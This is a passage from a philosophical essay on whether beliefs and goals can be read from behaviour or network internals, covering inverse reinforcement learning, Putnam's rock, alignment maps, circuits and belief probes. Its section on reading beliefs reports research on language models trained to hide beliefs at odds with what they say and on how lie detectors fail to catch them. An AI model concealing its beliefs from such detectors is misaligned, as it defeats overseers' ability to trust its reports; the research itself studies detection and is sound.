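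The counter never acts, so its behaviour can't favour one interpretation over another. Suppose someone connects it to a device that buys tickets worth £1 if the next toss is heads. After 3 heads and 1 tail, the device will pay up to 80 pence. An observer who assumes that it values £1 at exactly £1 will conclude that it expects heads with probability 0.8. But it might expect heads with probability 0.67 and value the prize at £1.20, since 4/6 × 1.20 = 0.80. After another head, the device would pay up to 82 pence on the first account and 86 pence on the second. Watching for longer would therefore settle the matter, but only if the observer can assume something about the device's goals, namely that the value it places on the prize stays the same.

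### Rewards that fit any behaviour

Goals are no easier to infer from behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning means working out, from an agent's behaviour, the reward that the behaviour maximises. A reward is a number measuring how good each action is in each situation. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed that the agent behaves optimally and characterised all the rewards that fit a known policy. The main difficulty they identified was that a great many rewards fit the same policy.

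Some of this freedom is harmless, like the choice of a temperature scale. Adding 10 to every reward, or doubling every reward, doesn't change what the agent chooses. But if every reward is zero, every policy is optimal, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out. This goal fits any behaviour, because an agent that doesn't care what happens can't make a mistake.

Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from its alternatives. This excludes the zero reward, but it also assumes that the agent has strong preferences. Suppose a woman always takes tea rather than coffee, and rewards range from −1 to 1. This method assigns 1 to tea and −1 to coffee, the strongest preference possible in that range. She would make the same choices if she liked tea only very slightly better.

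### Planners and rewards

People do not behave optimally. They forget things, misjudge risks and give in to temptation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, therefore divide an agent into a reward R and a planner p, which turns the reward into a policy π:

p(R) = π.

The planner contains all of the agent's rationality and biases. An observer who sees only the policy has to infer both. At least three planners fit the tea drinker's behaviour.

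| Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes whatever has the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Tea |
| Anti-rational: takes whatever has the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Tea |
| Indifferent: takes tea whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Tea |

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for every policy and every reward, some planner maps the reward to the policy. One such planner ignores the reward and always produces that policy. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward. More observation would not help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation.

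The forum post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares general relativity with a rival theory that makes exactly the same predictions, and notes that it makes no practical difference which one anyone uses. Ambiguity about an agent's preferences does matter to someone trying to satisfy them. A host who wants to please the tea drinker should serve tea if she is rational and coffee if she is anti-rational. If the rewards could be 1 and −1 either way round, the wrong drink leaves her 2 points worse off than the right one. Tossing a coin leaves her 1 point worse off on average, and no strategy guarantees a smaller loss. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a general theorem of this kind: whatever a helper does, there is some reward for which the result is at least half as bad as the worst possible.

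#### Why simplicity does not choose

Scientists usually deal with an excess of hypotheses by preferring simple ones. If ten measurements lie on a straight line, they choose the line over the infinitely many wavy curves that also pass through the points. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the hypothesis of an anti-rational tea drinker is not complicated in the way a wavy curve is, though it seems to be. They measure the complexity of an object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

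1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward that fit a policy can compute the policy with a short extra program, which applies the planner to the reward. So no pair that fits is much simpler than the policy.
2. Short programs can also build a rational, an anti-rational and an indifferent pair from the policy. For the rational pair, the reward is 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for everything else.
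3. Those three pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair that fits.
4. Reversing both the planner and the reward of any pair that fits gives another pair that fits and is about as simple.
5. A realistic account of a person's goals and biases contains a great deal of information that is not in the policy, so it is more complex than the three pairs.
6. A preference for simplicity therefore favours the three pairs over the realistic account, and cannot tell the realistic account from its reverse.

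To see how strong the preference could be, suppose a policy takes a million bits to describe, each of the three pairs takes 100 bits more than the policy, and the realistic account takes 1,000 bits more than the policy. If every extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability, each of the three pairs is 2⁹⁰⁰ times as probable as the realistic account.

Step 5 is a conjecture. In an experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods. A realistic account of human bias would have to include the size of this effect for each person and the reason it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and sometimes change their minds when somebody argues with them. This is reasonable evidence that no short rule leads from behaviour to goals, but someone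 might still find one. Step 4 is more secure because it would hold even then, since the reverse of any simple theory of human bias would be almost as simple as the theory itself.

The argument depends on the programming language. Somebody could design a language that expresses the realistic account in a single character, which would make that account the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, meaning that reasonable ones can express steps like "reverse the reward" briefly. This is plausible, but it means that "the simplest goal that fits" depends on an assumption about which languages are reasonable.

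Looking for short descriptions also reveals more about an agent than the result suggests. For the chess program that searches four moves ahead and counts a queen as 9 points, the shortest description of all its moves probably includes the search and the points. If so, the rational pair built from its moves must include them too, because its reward is 1 for whichever move the search selects. An observer who looks for short descriptions will therefore find the search and the points either way. The observer must still choose whether to count the search as part of the planner, so that the program wants good positions, or as part of the reward, so that the program wants only to make these moves. Both accounts contain Dennett's real pattern, but they differ in which part of it they call a goal.

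#### Opening the machine

An observer who could look inside the agent would know more. Suppose the tea drinker is a machine that stores the number 1 for tea and 0 for coffee and picks the drink with the larger number. The observer could then rule out a planner that ignores the numbers, but would still have to decide whether the stored number measures how good the drink is or how bad, because the wiring is the same in both cases.

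The meaning of "want" gives us a good reason to reject the anti-rational planner as an account of everything an agent does. Wanting tea is partly being inclined to take it when it is offered, so an agent that always pursues what it hates makes no sense. The meaning of the word is less useful for interpreting single choices. A smoker who wants to give up may still light a cigarette, and an observer has to decide whether that choice shows what the smoker wants or is a lapse.

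Armstrong and Mindermann call the extra premises that an observer needs *normative assumptions*. They point out that people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and do not come from observation. This is close to Davidson's case for the principle of charity, but Armstrong and Mindermann can prove that some such principle is necessary.

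They write of the "true decomposition" of a policy and worry that nobody can find it by watching. They do not conclude that people's goals depend on an interpreter. Their theorem establishes underdetermination, and McFadzean's dependence thesis follows only with the further premise that nothing beyond behaviour makes one decomposition true. The tea drinker would probably dispute that premise, since she presumably thinks she knows whether she likes tea. It is as open to dispute here as it was in Quine's argument about translation.

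### What mistakes can reveal

Observers can recover much more if they know how the agent turns rewards into choices. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents with entropy regularisation, which means that they value some randomness in their own choices as well as reward. In the simplest case, a single choice without later consequences, such an agent's odds are

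P(tea) / P(coffee) = e^(R(tea) − R(coffee)).

If a man takes tea 73 per cent of the time, tea is worth about 1 more to him than coffee. A reward of zero for both no longer fits, because he would then have chosen each drink half the time. Because he sometimes takes coffee, we can tell how strongly he prefers tea, which we can't do for the woman who always takes tea.

Most choices do have later consequences, and these bring back some of the ambiguity. Suppose that a child can eat carrots or bread, and that cake follows the carrots but not the bread. Let D be how much better the child likes carrots than bread, C the value of the cake, and γ the discount factor, the weight that the child gives to a reward one step later. The odds of choosing carrots are then e^(D + γC). If a child with γ = 0.9 chooses carrots 73 per cent of the time,

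D + 0.9C = 1.

One equation cannot fix two unknowns. The child may be fond of carrots, or may eat them only for the sake of the cake. Now suppose that a less patient child with the same tastes and γ = 0.5 chooses carrots only 27 per cent of the time, so that

D + 0.5C = −1.

Subtracting gives 0.4C = 2, so C = 5 and D = −3.5. Both children dislike carrots and love cake. Observing them in a second environment would also have identified these tastes. In a house without cake, they would choose carrots about 3 per cent of the time.

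Cao and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. Choices made for the same reward under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, determine the reward up to a constant. But the observer must know the discount factors, that the reward is the same in both cases and, above all, the planner. An agent whose odds of choosing tea were reversed, to e^(R(coffee) − R(tea)), would also take tea 73 per cent of the time if tea were worth 1 *less* to it than coffee. The theorem can determine the reward because it assumes the planner is known, so it does not conflict with Armstrong and Mindermann's.

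### Beliefs and goals together

In their formal version of the intentional stance, McGregor and colleagues let the observer choose beliefs and goals together. The observer knows how a system would respond to any series of inputs, but not how it works inside. The observer imagines an environment that receives the system's actions and sends back sensor readings, along with a signal of success that the system cannot detect. The observer may ascribe this environment to the system if no other policy would be more likely to succeed at least once in it. The imagined environment represents both what the system believes and what it wants, and it need not resemble the system's real surroundings.

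Every system has at least one permissible interpretation. In an environment where success is impossible, every policy has the same zero chance of success, so every policy is optimal. An observer can therefore interpret any system, even a doorstop, as pursuing something it believes to be impossible. This environment corresponds to Ng and Russell's zero reward and is equally uninformative.

A description of a system's beliefs and goals is more informative if the system's policy is the *only* optimal one for them, because anyone who knew the description could then work out the behaviour. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) proves that a description of this kind exists for a policy if and only if the policy is deterministic.

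A random policy cannot be the only optimal policy, because it is a mixture of other policies. Suppose a system tosses a coin once, then takes tea for ever if it lands heads and coffee for ever if it lands tails. Its chance of success is the average of the chances of always taking tea and always taking coffee. One of those two policies must do at least as well as the average, and so at least as well as tossing the coin.

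For a deterministic policy, the proof constructs an environment in which success occurs with probability ¾ at each step, as long as the system has done exactly what the policy prescribes at all earlier steps. After any departure, success never occurs again. A system that always follows the policy fails n times in a row with probability (¼)ⁿ, which tends to zero as n grows, so it is certain to succeed eventually. A system that departs in its first action has one chance and succeeds with probability ¾. One that departs in its second action has two chances and succeeds with probability 15/16. Every departure leaves some chance of never succeeding, so only the policy is optimal.

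In effect, the ascribed belief is "I must do precisely what I am about to do, or all hope is lost." An observer could ascribe it even to a clock. McGregor and colleagues doubt that doing so will often be useful, and because of their theorem they also doubt that behaviour alone could ever distinguish agents from other systems. The theorem's dividing line has little to do with agency, since it separates a clock from a person who sometimes decides by tossing a coin.

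The line also moves if the observer considers fewer alternatives. In a version of the absent-minded driver puzzle, a driver has to leave the motorway at the second exit, but all exits look the same and the driver can't remember passing any. Leaving at each exit with probability q succeeds with probability (1 − q)q, which is greatest when q = ½, so the single best policy without memory is random. A description can therefore single out the absent-minded driver only if the observer has already excluded drivers with memories.

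#### Updating on not having succeeded

McGregor and colleagues prove a theorem about how the ascribed beliefs should change as the system acts. If an environment is a permissible interpretation now, then after the next step a version of it updated on what the system did and sensed is also permissible. The update also assumes that the system has not yet succeeded, even if it probably has.

A castaway who has thrown a message in a bottle into the sea reasons in the same way. If someone has found the bottle, help is coming and nothing she does matters, but if nobody has, she needs to light a fire. So she should plan as though nobody has found it, however likely it is that someone has.

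A numerical example from the 2025 proofs shows what goes wrong otherwise. At each step the system chooses 0 or 1, and it succeeds with probability ¾ if success is still possible. Choosing 1 before the first success makes success impossible at all later steps, as does choosing 0 after it. The system can't tell whether it has succeeded, and it needs only one success, so the best policy is to always choose 0.

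Suppose that it has chosen 0 once. By ordinary Bayesian updating, the probability that it has succeeded is ¾. If it now looked for the policy with the best chance of success from here on, it would calculate

- always 0: ¼ × 1 + ¾ × ¾ = 13/16;
- always 1: ¼ × ¾ + ¾ × 1 = 15/16.

It would switch to choosing 1 and spoil an optimal plan for a second success that is worth nothing. If it assumes that it has not yet succeeded, always choosing 0 succeeds with probability 1 and always choosing 1 succeeds with probability ¾, so it correctly keeps choosing 0.

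McGregor and colleagues call this updating "value-laden", because the system's beliefs depend partly on a fact about its goal. An observer can use ordinary updating instead by imagining an environment in which success can occur only once. On this interpretation, the system believes there is a 75 per cent chance that it has already succeeded, and it chooses 0 in case it has not. Under the original interpretation, the system is sure that it has not succeeded. Its behaviour is the same under both interpretations, so observing more of it could not decide between them. This is a clearer case for the dependence thesis than the coin counter, because the observers disagree about a belief that guides action, not just one that is stored in a register and has no effect on action.

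#### Looking at the inside as well

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, keep beliefs and goals apart, and tie both to the system's internal states. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem in which an agent has to earn rewards in a world whose state it cannot observe directly. To interpret a machine as solving one, an observer needs an interpretation map ψ that satisfies the consistency rule, adjusted for the effects of the machine's actions. The machine's action in each state m must also be the best action for the belief assigned to that state:

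action(m) = π*(ψ(m)),

where π* is the optimal policy for the problem.

In their worked example, the machine's state is a number m between 0 and 1. The machine performs one action when m is below 0.1188 and another when m is above it. An observer can read m as the probability that a hidden world is in one of two conditions, and can show that the machine always does what would be best for someone with that degree of belief. The hidden world and the rewards that determine which action is best exist only in the interpretation.

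Dennett judged an interpretation by how well it predicted behaviour. Biehl and Virgo instead assume that the observer already knows how the machine works, and ask whether the interpretation is consistent with those workings, so even Dennett's Martians could apply their test. But the machine's actions only have to be the best ones in the world that the observer says the machine believes in, and the observer may choose a world quite unlike the real one.

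### Choosing among permissible interpretations

If every system can be interpreted as having beliefs and goals, saying that a particular system has them is nearly uninformative. McGregor and colleagues accept that their framework offers no way to say that one permissible interpretation is better than another, but they suspect that accounting for limited rationality would provide one. For example, the chess program searches four moves ahead and loses its queen to a trap beyond that range. To interpret it as perfectly rational, an observer must invent a world in which losing the queen was the right thing to do. If the observer compares it only with other programs that search four moves ahead, they can say that it was trying to win and did not see the trap. This explanation is much more natural, but it requires the observer to decide what the program's limits are.

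Interpretations are also used to predict behaviour in new situations. The theorems assume that the observer knows the entire policy, but real observers see a few choices and have to guess the rest. An observer who has watched the tea drinker for a week and concludes only that she takes tea whatever the rewards are cannot predict what she will do when the café runs out of tea. An observer who concludes that she dislikes bitter drinks can predict that she will refuse black coffee and accept lemonade. This favours interpretations with substantial goals over the indifferent planner, but not over the anti-rational planner, since one that loves bitter drinks would make the same choices.

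Another restriction requires the system's model to match its real surroundings. If the coin really lands heads 60 per cent of the time, this excludes the interpretation in which the counter considers only 75 and 25 per cent as possible probabilities of heads. Work on the free energy principle, a theory that treats brains and other physical systems as if they were inferring the causes of their inputs, takes roughly this approach and tends to look for a single privileged interpretation. As Biehl and Virgo point out, a system can then no longer have the wrong model of the world, which is something people often want to say about each other.

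History might instead determine which interpretation is correct. Virgo and colleagues mention that a device's designer may have intended one interpretation, or evolution may have selected for it. If the designer of the coin counter meant it to start with 1 imaginary head and 1 imaginary tail, there is a good sense in which it expects heads with probability 0.67. Appealing to history works less well for people. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left many descendants, but a couple who use contraception are not failing to pursue their own goals. Armstrong and Mindermann say that human goals are not the same as evolution's.

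The observer can also decline to choose an interpretation and assert only what holds under all those not yet ruled out. The coin counter's expectation of heads rises after each head and falls after each tail, however many imaginary tosses an observer adds. The same is true if the counter considers only biases of 75 and 25 per cent. So "It now expects heads more than it did before the last toss" can be true without anyone settling the exact probability, as long as everyone excludes trivial interpretations on which the counter never learns. This method establishes much less about the tea drinker's psychology. If the rational and anti-rational planners both remain possible, the observers agree that she cares which drink she gets, but not on whether she would be glad to get the tea.

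## Experiments on neural networks and what the chosen method contributes

An observer of the tea drinker has little to go on except her choices, but researchers can record every number inside an artificial neural network, change any of them and run the network again. If several interpretations fit an agent only because observers cannot see inside it, then several should not fit one of these networks. McFadzean applies his view to language models, so it matters how far a finding about a network depends on the method that produced it.

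### Putnam's rock

In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary object implements every finite-state automaton, a machine defined by a finite list of states and a rule for which state follows which. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the proof and answers it. Take a rock between 12:00 and 12:07, and a machine that alternates between states A and B. The rock is never in exactly the same physical condition twice, because radiation and gravity from outside keep altering it. Let s₁ to s₇ be its conditions in the seven successive minutes, and define

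A = s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇

B = s₂ or s₄ or s₆.

Under this mapping, the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA, as the machine does. An interpreter can match the rock to any other sequence in the same way.

Chalmers replied that an implementation must also make the right transitions in circumstances that didn't arise. If the sun had come out at 12:03, the rock might never have reached s₄. And if the machine's rule also covers states C and D, which it didn't enter that day, the mapping doesn't determine what the rock would have done in them.

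He then showed that this requirement is easier to meet than it looks. Suppose an object contains a clock, which runs through its states reliably, and a dial, which stays where someone sets it. An interpreter can pair the clock's states with the machine's actual run when the dial is at 1, with a run starting from state C when the dial is at 2, and so on. Every transition is then reliable, so the object implements every automaton that takes no input. The problem remains for automata that take inputs. A device that has a dial, records its inputs and always outputs 0 would implement a program that checks whether each input number is prime and then outputs 0 whatever the result.

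To solve this, Chalmers considered machines whose states have several parts, and required a separate region of the object for each part. The regions must then respond correctly in every combination. An object could do this without the right organisation only if each region recorded the previous contents of all of them. With three regions, the records triple in length at every step. After 100 steps they are 3¹⁰⁰ ≈ 5 × 10⁴⁷ times their original length, which is too long for any physical object to store. Chalmers admitted that such an object would still pass his test if it existed, and that he did not know exactly what condition to add.

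Chalmers agreed that an observer can choose among the automata an object implements, but held that whether it implements a given one is an objective matter. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defended a weaker form of Putnam's result, on which every open system implements the trace of an automaton's run over a limited time. Chalmers could accept this, since he objected that implementing a trace falls far short of implementing an automaton. He and Bishop disagree about whether what a system would do in circumstances that never arise can matter to what it is thinking now.

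### Maps that fit untrained networks

Neural networks have parts and take inputs, so they seem safe from Putnam's trick. A network passes its input through layers, and the state of each layer is a list of numbers called activations. To show that a network carries out an algorithm, researchers have to locate each of the algorithm's variables in the activations. They do this with an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites a layer's activations as a new list in which different entries stand for different variables.

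A standard task presents four objects and asks whether the first pair match or differ in the same way as the second pair. One algorithm works out whether the first two match, then whether the last two match, and then compares the two answers. Researchers test an alignment map by intervening:

1. They run the network on circle, circle, star, moon. The first pair match and the second pair differ, so the correct answer is "no".
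2. They run it on another input in which the first pair differ, and use the map to find the entries that supposedly record this.
3. They copy those entries into the first run, convert the list back into activations and let the network finish.
4. If the entries mean what the researchers think, the network should now answer "yes", because both pairs count as different.

The score is the percentage of such trials in which the network gives the answer the algorithm would give. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be as complicated as anyone likes, any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that performs the task, under fairly mild conditions. The main ones are that no layer loses information about the input, that each layer can produce every possible output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's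 variables. Roughly, if the activations still identify the input, a complicated enough map can compute the value the algorithm would give each variable, and then set the activations to ones that lead to the required answer.

The experiments went further than the theorem, which covers only networks that can do the task. Sutter and colleagues compared linear maps, which in effect rotate the list of activations, with non-linear maps that were themselves neural networks. They did this for the matching task and for a second task, in which language models from the Pythia family had to complete sentences. For instance, if Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the correct continuation is "Juana".

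| Network | Can it do the task? | Score with a linear map | Score with a non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network trained on matching | Yes | Much lower in the third layer than before it | Nearly perfect in every layer |
| The same network before training | No | Lower, and rises with training | Over 80% |
| Largest Pythia model after training | Yes | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| The same model before training | No | Lower, and rises with training | Nearly perfect |

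An untrained network consists of random numbers and contains no information about Juana. The competence must have come from the map, which had been trained on the algorithm's answers. Linear maps also contribute some competence, since they sometimes scored higher than the network's accuracy on the task.

When Sutter and colleagues tested a non-linear map on names that had not appeared in its training, the score was low. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) treat the theorem as a stronger version of Putnam's argument. They accept that a network implements an algorithm even under a very contrived map, because the map lets someone control the network. But they think a good explanation should also predict what happens in new cases. For example, a child who matches pairs of shapes and faces by the three-step algorithm should also manage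 arrows that point up or down. The non-linear map gives no such prediction, because it fails on new names.

The claim "this network computes whether the first pair match" can therefore be true of an untrained network if any map is allowed and false if only linear maps are. This fits McFadzean's dependence thesis well. But if a medical test came back positive for every patient, and even for inanimate objects, we should conclude that the test is bad, not that nobody has the disease. The experiments similarly show that the method lacks a constraint, and there may still be a fact about what the network computes.

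It is harder to say which constraint to add. Sutter and colleagues were inclined to favour linear maps in the mango task, because the scores of linear maps followed the model's real performance more closely, but they could not formally justify this preference. Geiger and colleagues expect the right restriction to vary with the kind of system and with what people want to explain. Requiring maps to predict new cases is better justified than requiring them to be linear, because it doesn't depend on assuming in advance how networks store information.

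### Many circuits in one small network

A different method starts by looking for a circuit, a subset of a network's neurons and connections that does the job by itself. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tried it on a network small enough to check exhaustively, with two hidden layers of three neurons. The network computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There is more than one way to do this:

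- (A or B) and not (A and B);
- (A and not B) or (B and not A).

They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates, about 45,500 in all. They also started with two algorithms and looked for neurons that behaved like each algorithm's variables under intervention. This gave 159 perfect placements, including some for each algorithm.

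Some of these explanations are compatible, since the 85 circuits can all be sufficient for XOR. To learn which of them the whole network relies on, researchers have to disable parts of it, which the criterion for a perfect circuit does not require. The rival readings of a single circuit are more troublesome because they assign different functions to the same neuron.

The problem got worse as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, with the median number of circuit interpretations rising from 38 to 910,000. Training the network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. This resembles the result of Richens and colleagues, in which an agent's competence at many goals narrowed down the model it must contain. These are toy networks, and nobody could enumerate the circuits of a large language model. But Méloux and colleagues also studied a bigger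 network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

They doubt that a preference for simplicity would solve the problem, since it would mean rejecting a completely different explanation because it uses one extra neuron. They also consider leaving the problem unsolved and accepting any explanation that lets us predict and control the network. The result is awkward in another way for McFadzean, who treats an agent's internal model as more firmly in the agent than its beliefs are. The explanations here are purely functional descriptions, and there are still tens of thousands of them even with complete access to the network.

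### Reading beliefs from activations

Researchers look for beliefs inside a language model with a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's activations as its input. In the simplest case, if *h* is the list of activations when the model reads a sentence, the probe computes

P(true) = σ(w · h + b),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The weights *w* and the constant *b* come from training on sentences already labelled true or false. If the probe then classifies new sentences correctly, it is tempting to say that it has found what the model believes.

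In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested two early methods of this kind and found that they failed to generalise in very basic ways. Probes trained on plain statements did badly on statements containing "not". A probe that had only learned to associate Paris with France, for example, would classify "Paris is not in France" as true. The second method needed no labels and looked for a feature that gives a sentence and its negation probabilities adding up to one. Levinstein and Herrmann objected that truth isn't the only such feature, since being commonly accepted behaves much the same way.

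Even a probe that generalised would not show that something inside a system represents a property. Geiger and colleagues list three conditions for representation: the internal state carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the state can get the property wrong. A probe tests only the first. A bank's records of card payments carry information about who is on holiday, but the bank may never use them for that purpose. To test for use, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the model's answers change accordingly, which brings back the problem of choosing a map.

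Testing whether a probe detects a mistaken or concealed belief also requires another way of knowing what the model believes. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs at odds with what they said, and confirmed those beliefs from the models' written reasoning and their behaviour on further tasks. Cooney compared two kinds of activation probe, a detector based on the probabilities of the model's words, and a judge that read the model's written reasoning. On 31 other models that were only prompted to lie, all four detectors did better the more capable the model was. On the 13 trained models, the probes and the probability-based detector did much worse, and only the judge still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, where guessing would score 0.5.

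Cooney points out that this result is partly an artefact of the verification, which favoured beliefs that show up in written reasoning. A judge that reads the reasoning will naturally detect those beliefs. The experiment would have missed any beliefs that the models didn't express in writing. It is good evidence against relying on current probes, but it can't establish that a model's beliefs are located in its written reasoning.

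Role-play makes it unclear whose beliefs a probe should track. If a user asks a language model to speak as a conspiracy theorist and it writes that the Moon landings were faked, it is unclear whether the model is lying, because the character believes the claim but the model may contain plenty of information against it. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models playing such characters and tested eight existing probes on them. Many failed to flag the falsehoods, especially when they had to separate correct from incorrect answers given under the same persona prompt. A probe that had learned to recognise suspicious prompts would fail in this way, and such a probe is defective on any view of belief. Whether it is also a defect for a probe to track the character's beliefs depends on whether the model or the character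 is supposed to be the believer, which researchers have to decide before testing the probe.

### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, avoid activations altogether. They ask whether an observer who ascribes a belief to a model can predict what it will do next, which is close to Dennett's test. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and social science experiments with unknown results. For every case they asked 16 questions. Some asked for a probability and others for a decision, and several of the decisions were equivalent. For example, they might tell a model to order a kidney test if

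- the chance of disease is above 20 per cent;
- missing a case is four times as bad as a needless test;
- a bet on disease, which wins 4 points or loses 1, is worth taking.

All three come to the same thing, because a bet of this kind pays on average when the probability exceeds 1/(4 + 1).

The hypothesis is that one number *z*, the model's degree of belief, lies behind all 16 answers. Smolin and Wilder note that this would be empty without restrictions, since a single real number can in principle encode any behaviour. They therefore require a simple relationship between belief and action. In one version,

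logit P(act) = α + β(logit z − logit τ),

where τ is the threshold in the instructions and logit *p* means the logarithm of the odds *p*/(1 − *p*). Suppose α = 0, β = 2 and τ = 20 per cent. A model that gives disease a probability of one third will order the test 80 per cent of the time, and one that gives it one ninth will do so 20 per cent of the time. As β rises, the choice comes closer to a sharp cut-off at the threshold.

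The most capable models fitted this pattern well. When Smolin and Wilder inferred *z* from some answers and predicted the others, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order 80 to 95 per cent of the time. The predictions also worked for subject areas and ways of posing the decision that were not used to fit the formula. Giving each model two hidden numbers, or using a more flexible formula, did not detectably improve the results. Weaker models were much less predictable, and often needed a higher probability to act when the decision was described as a bet.

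This is the best evidence so far that ascribing beliefs to a language model is useful. The ascribed beliefs predict unfamiliar cases, which the contrived alignment maps could not do. The evidence still depends on the observer's choices. Smolin and Wilder fix the scale of *z* by taking a model's stated probabilities roughly at face value. They also assume that greater belief makes the matching action more likely, which excludes Armstrong and Mindermann's anti-rational planner from the start. These assumptions are reasonable, but as Smolin and Wilder acknowledge, a sceptic can accept every prediction and still deny that *z* is a belief. Block's lookup-table machine would also pass if its programmers had filled it with consistent answers.

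Smolin and Wilder also tested whether a belief belongs to the network or to a particular conversation. They had two models reason about each case several times, and asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a single case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. So "the model thinks this player is the werewolf" may be true of one conversation and false of another, even when the same network runs both.

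Other work requires less than a single coherent state of belief. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that language models show little exact coherence, and proposes measuring how stable a belief is within the rest of what a model accepts, separately from how strongly the model holds it. On this approach, a model can be closer to or further from having a belief, and an observer can measure this without first choosing a cut-off.

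### Whether machines and people are alike

McFadzean claims that beliefs belong to models of agents. He applies this claim to both people and language models because a brain's neurons and a network's numbers contain only changing states, not propositions. *The Nature of Beliefs* therefore rejects the idea that beliefs are brain states.

The symmetry between brains and networks is attractive as a warning against double standards. Failing to find a sentence written in a network counts against its having beliefs only if a similar search of a brain would find one. But it does not follow that both lack beliefs, because a belief might be a pattern across many neurons that nobody would find by inspecting them one at a time. Probes and interventions are meant to find out whether such patterns exist, so McFadzean needs to wait for the results or explain why no result could matter. The two cases also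 differ in practice, because a person has one body and one continuous memory, which usually makes it obvious whose belief is in question, while one network can conduct thousands of conversations and play a different character in each.

David Chalmers has since argued, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, that we can understand language models as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires without settling any of this. Roughly, a system quasi-believes something if we can interpret its behaviour as that of a believer. On his view, the quasi-agent is a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation, not the network or the hardware that runs it. This fits the finding that beliefs vary between lines of reasoning.

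Chalmers admits that this definition only stipulates the meaning of a new word, whereas interpretivists offer it as a theory of belief. He grants that it is loose enough for a robot vacuum cleaner to have some quasi-beliefs. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, still finds the new terms useful because people can use them without attributing human beliefs to language models. McFadzean says that every speaker fixes a background model without saying so, and Chalmers fixes his explicitly. Because he can do this while leaving open whether real belief depends on interpretation, his proposal does not support McFadzean's stronger claim.

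A realist would prefer to look for the representations. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet key conditions of several theories of what makes an inner state represent something, including theories based on its information, causes, structure and function. They find the evidence that models have stable dispositions to act less conclusive. Levinstein had previously judged the early probes inadequate, which is consistent with this argument because a model can contain representations that a particular probe fails to find. Realists still need a method that finds representations in new settings and does not find them in networks with random weights.

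## Whether truth given a model is relative truth

Conditionalism holds that what is true of an agent depends on a background model, so it seems that anyone can make any attribution true by choosing a suitable model. Researchers who look for beliefs inside a network face a similar problem, because they want a method that succeeds only when the beliefs are there. There appears to be no published criticism of McFadzean's essays, so the objections here come from debates about related views.

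### Attributions that cannot fail

Suppose someone announces that a thermostat wants to see Paris. An objector to conditionalism could argue as follows.

1. A claim about an agent is true or false only given a background model.
2. For any attribution, someone can write a background model that contains it, such as one that includes the sentence "Thermostats want to see Paris".
3. Given that model, the thermostat wants to see Paris.
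4. Nothing outside all background models makes one of them correct.
5. Therefore the attribution is as true as any other claim about an agent.

A conditionalist can accept the first three steps without much difficulty. "Given that thermostats want to see Paris, this one does" is true in the same way as "If all swans are green, this swan is green." The thermostat claim would still be true if the switch were stuck or nobody had ever connected the thermostat to a boiler, so we learn nothing about the device from it.

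The claim "Given that a system wants whatever condition it reliably acts to restore, this thermostat wants the room to be at 20°C" is true of a working thermostat and false of one with a stuck switch. The background model defines wanting, but someone has to examine the device to find out whether it meets the definition.

The fourth step is harder to deal with. Two models can both make the answer depend on facts about the device and still give opposite answers. Suppose Ann and Ben are looking at a thermostat set to 20°C. Ann says it wants 20°C, because on her model a system wants whatever it reliably acts to restore. Ben says it doesn't, because on his model a system wants something only if it would try another way of getting it when the first failed, as a cat tries the window when the door is shut. If the boiler breaks down, the thermostat only keeps its switch closed. Ann and Ben agree about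 the strip, the switch and everything the heating will do. Are they both right about whether the thermostat wants 20°C?

### Three kinds of dependence

Whether truth given a model is relative truth depends on how the background model affects the truth of claims about an agent. In *Assessment Sensitivity*, John MacFarlane (2014) distinguishes several ways in which truth can depend on something like a standard or a taste, three of which matter here.

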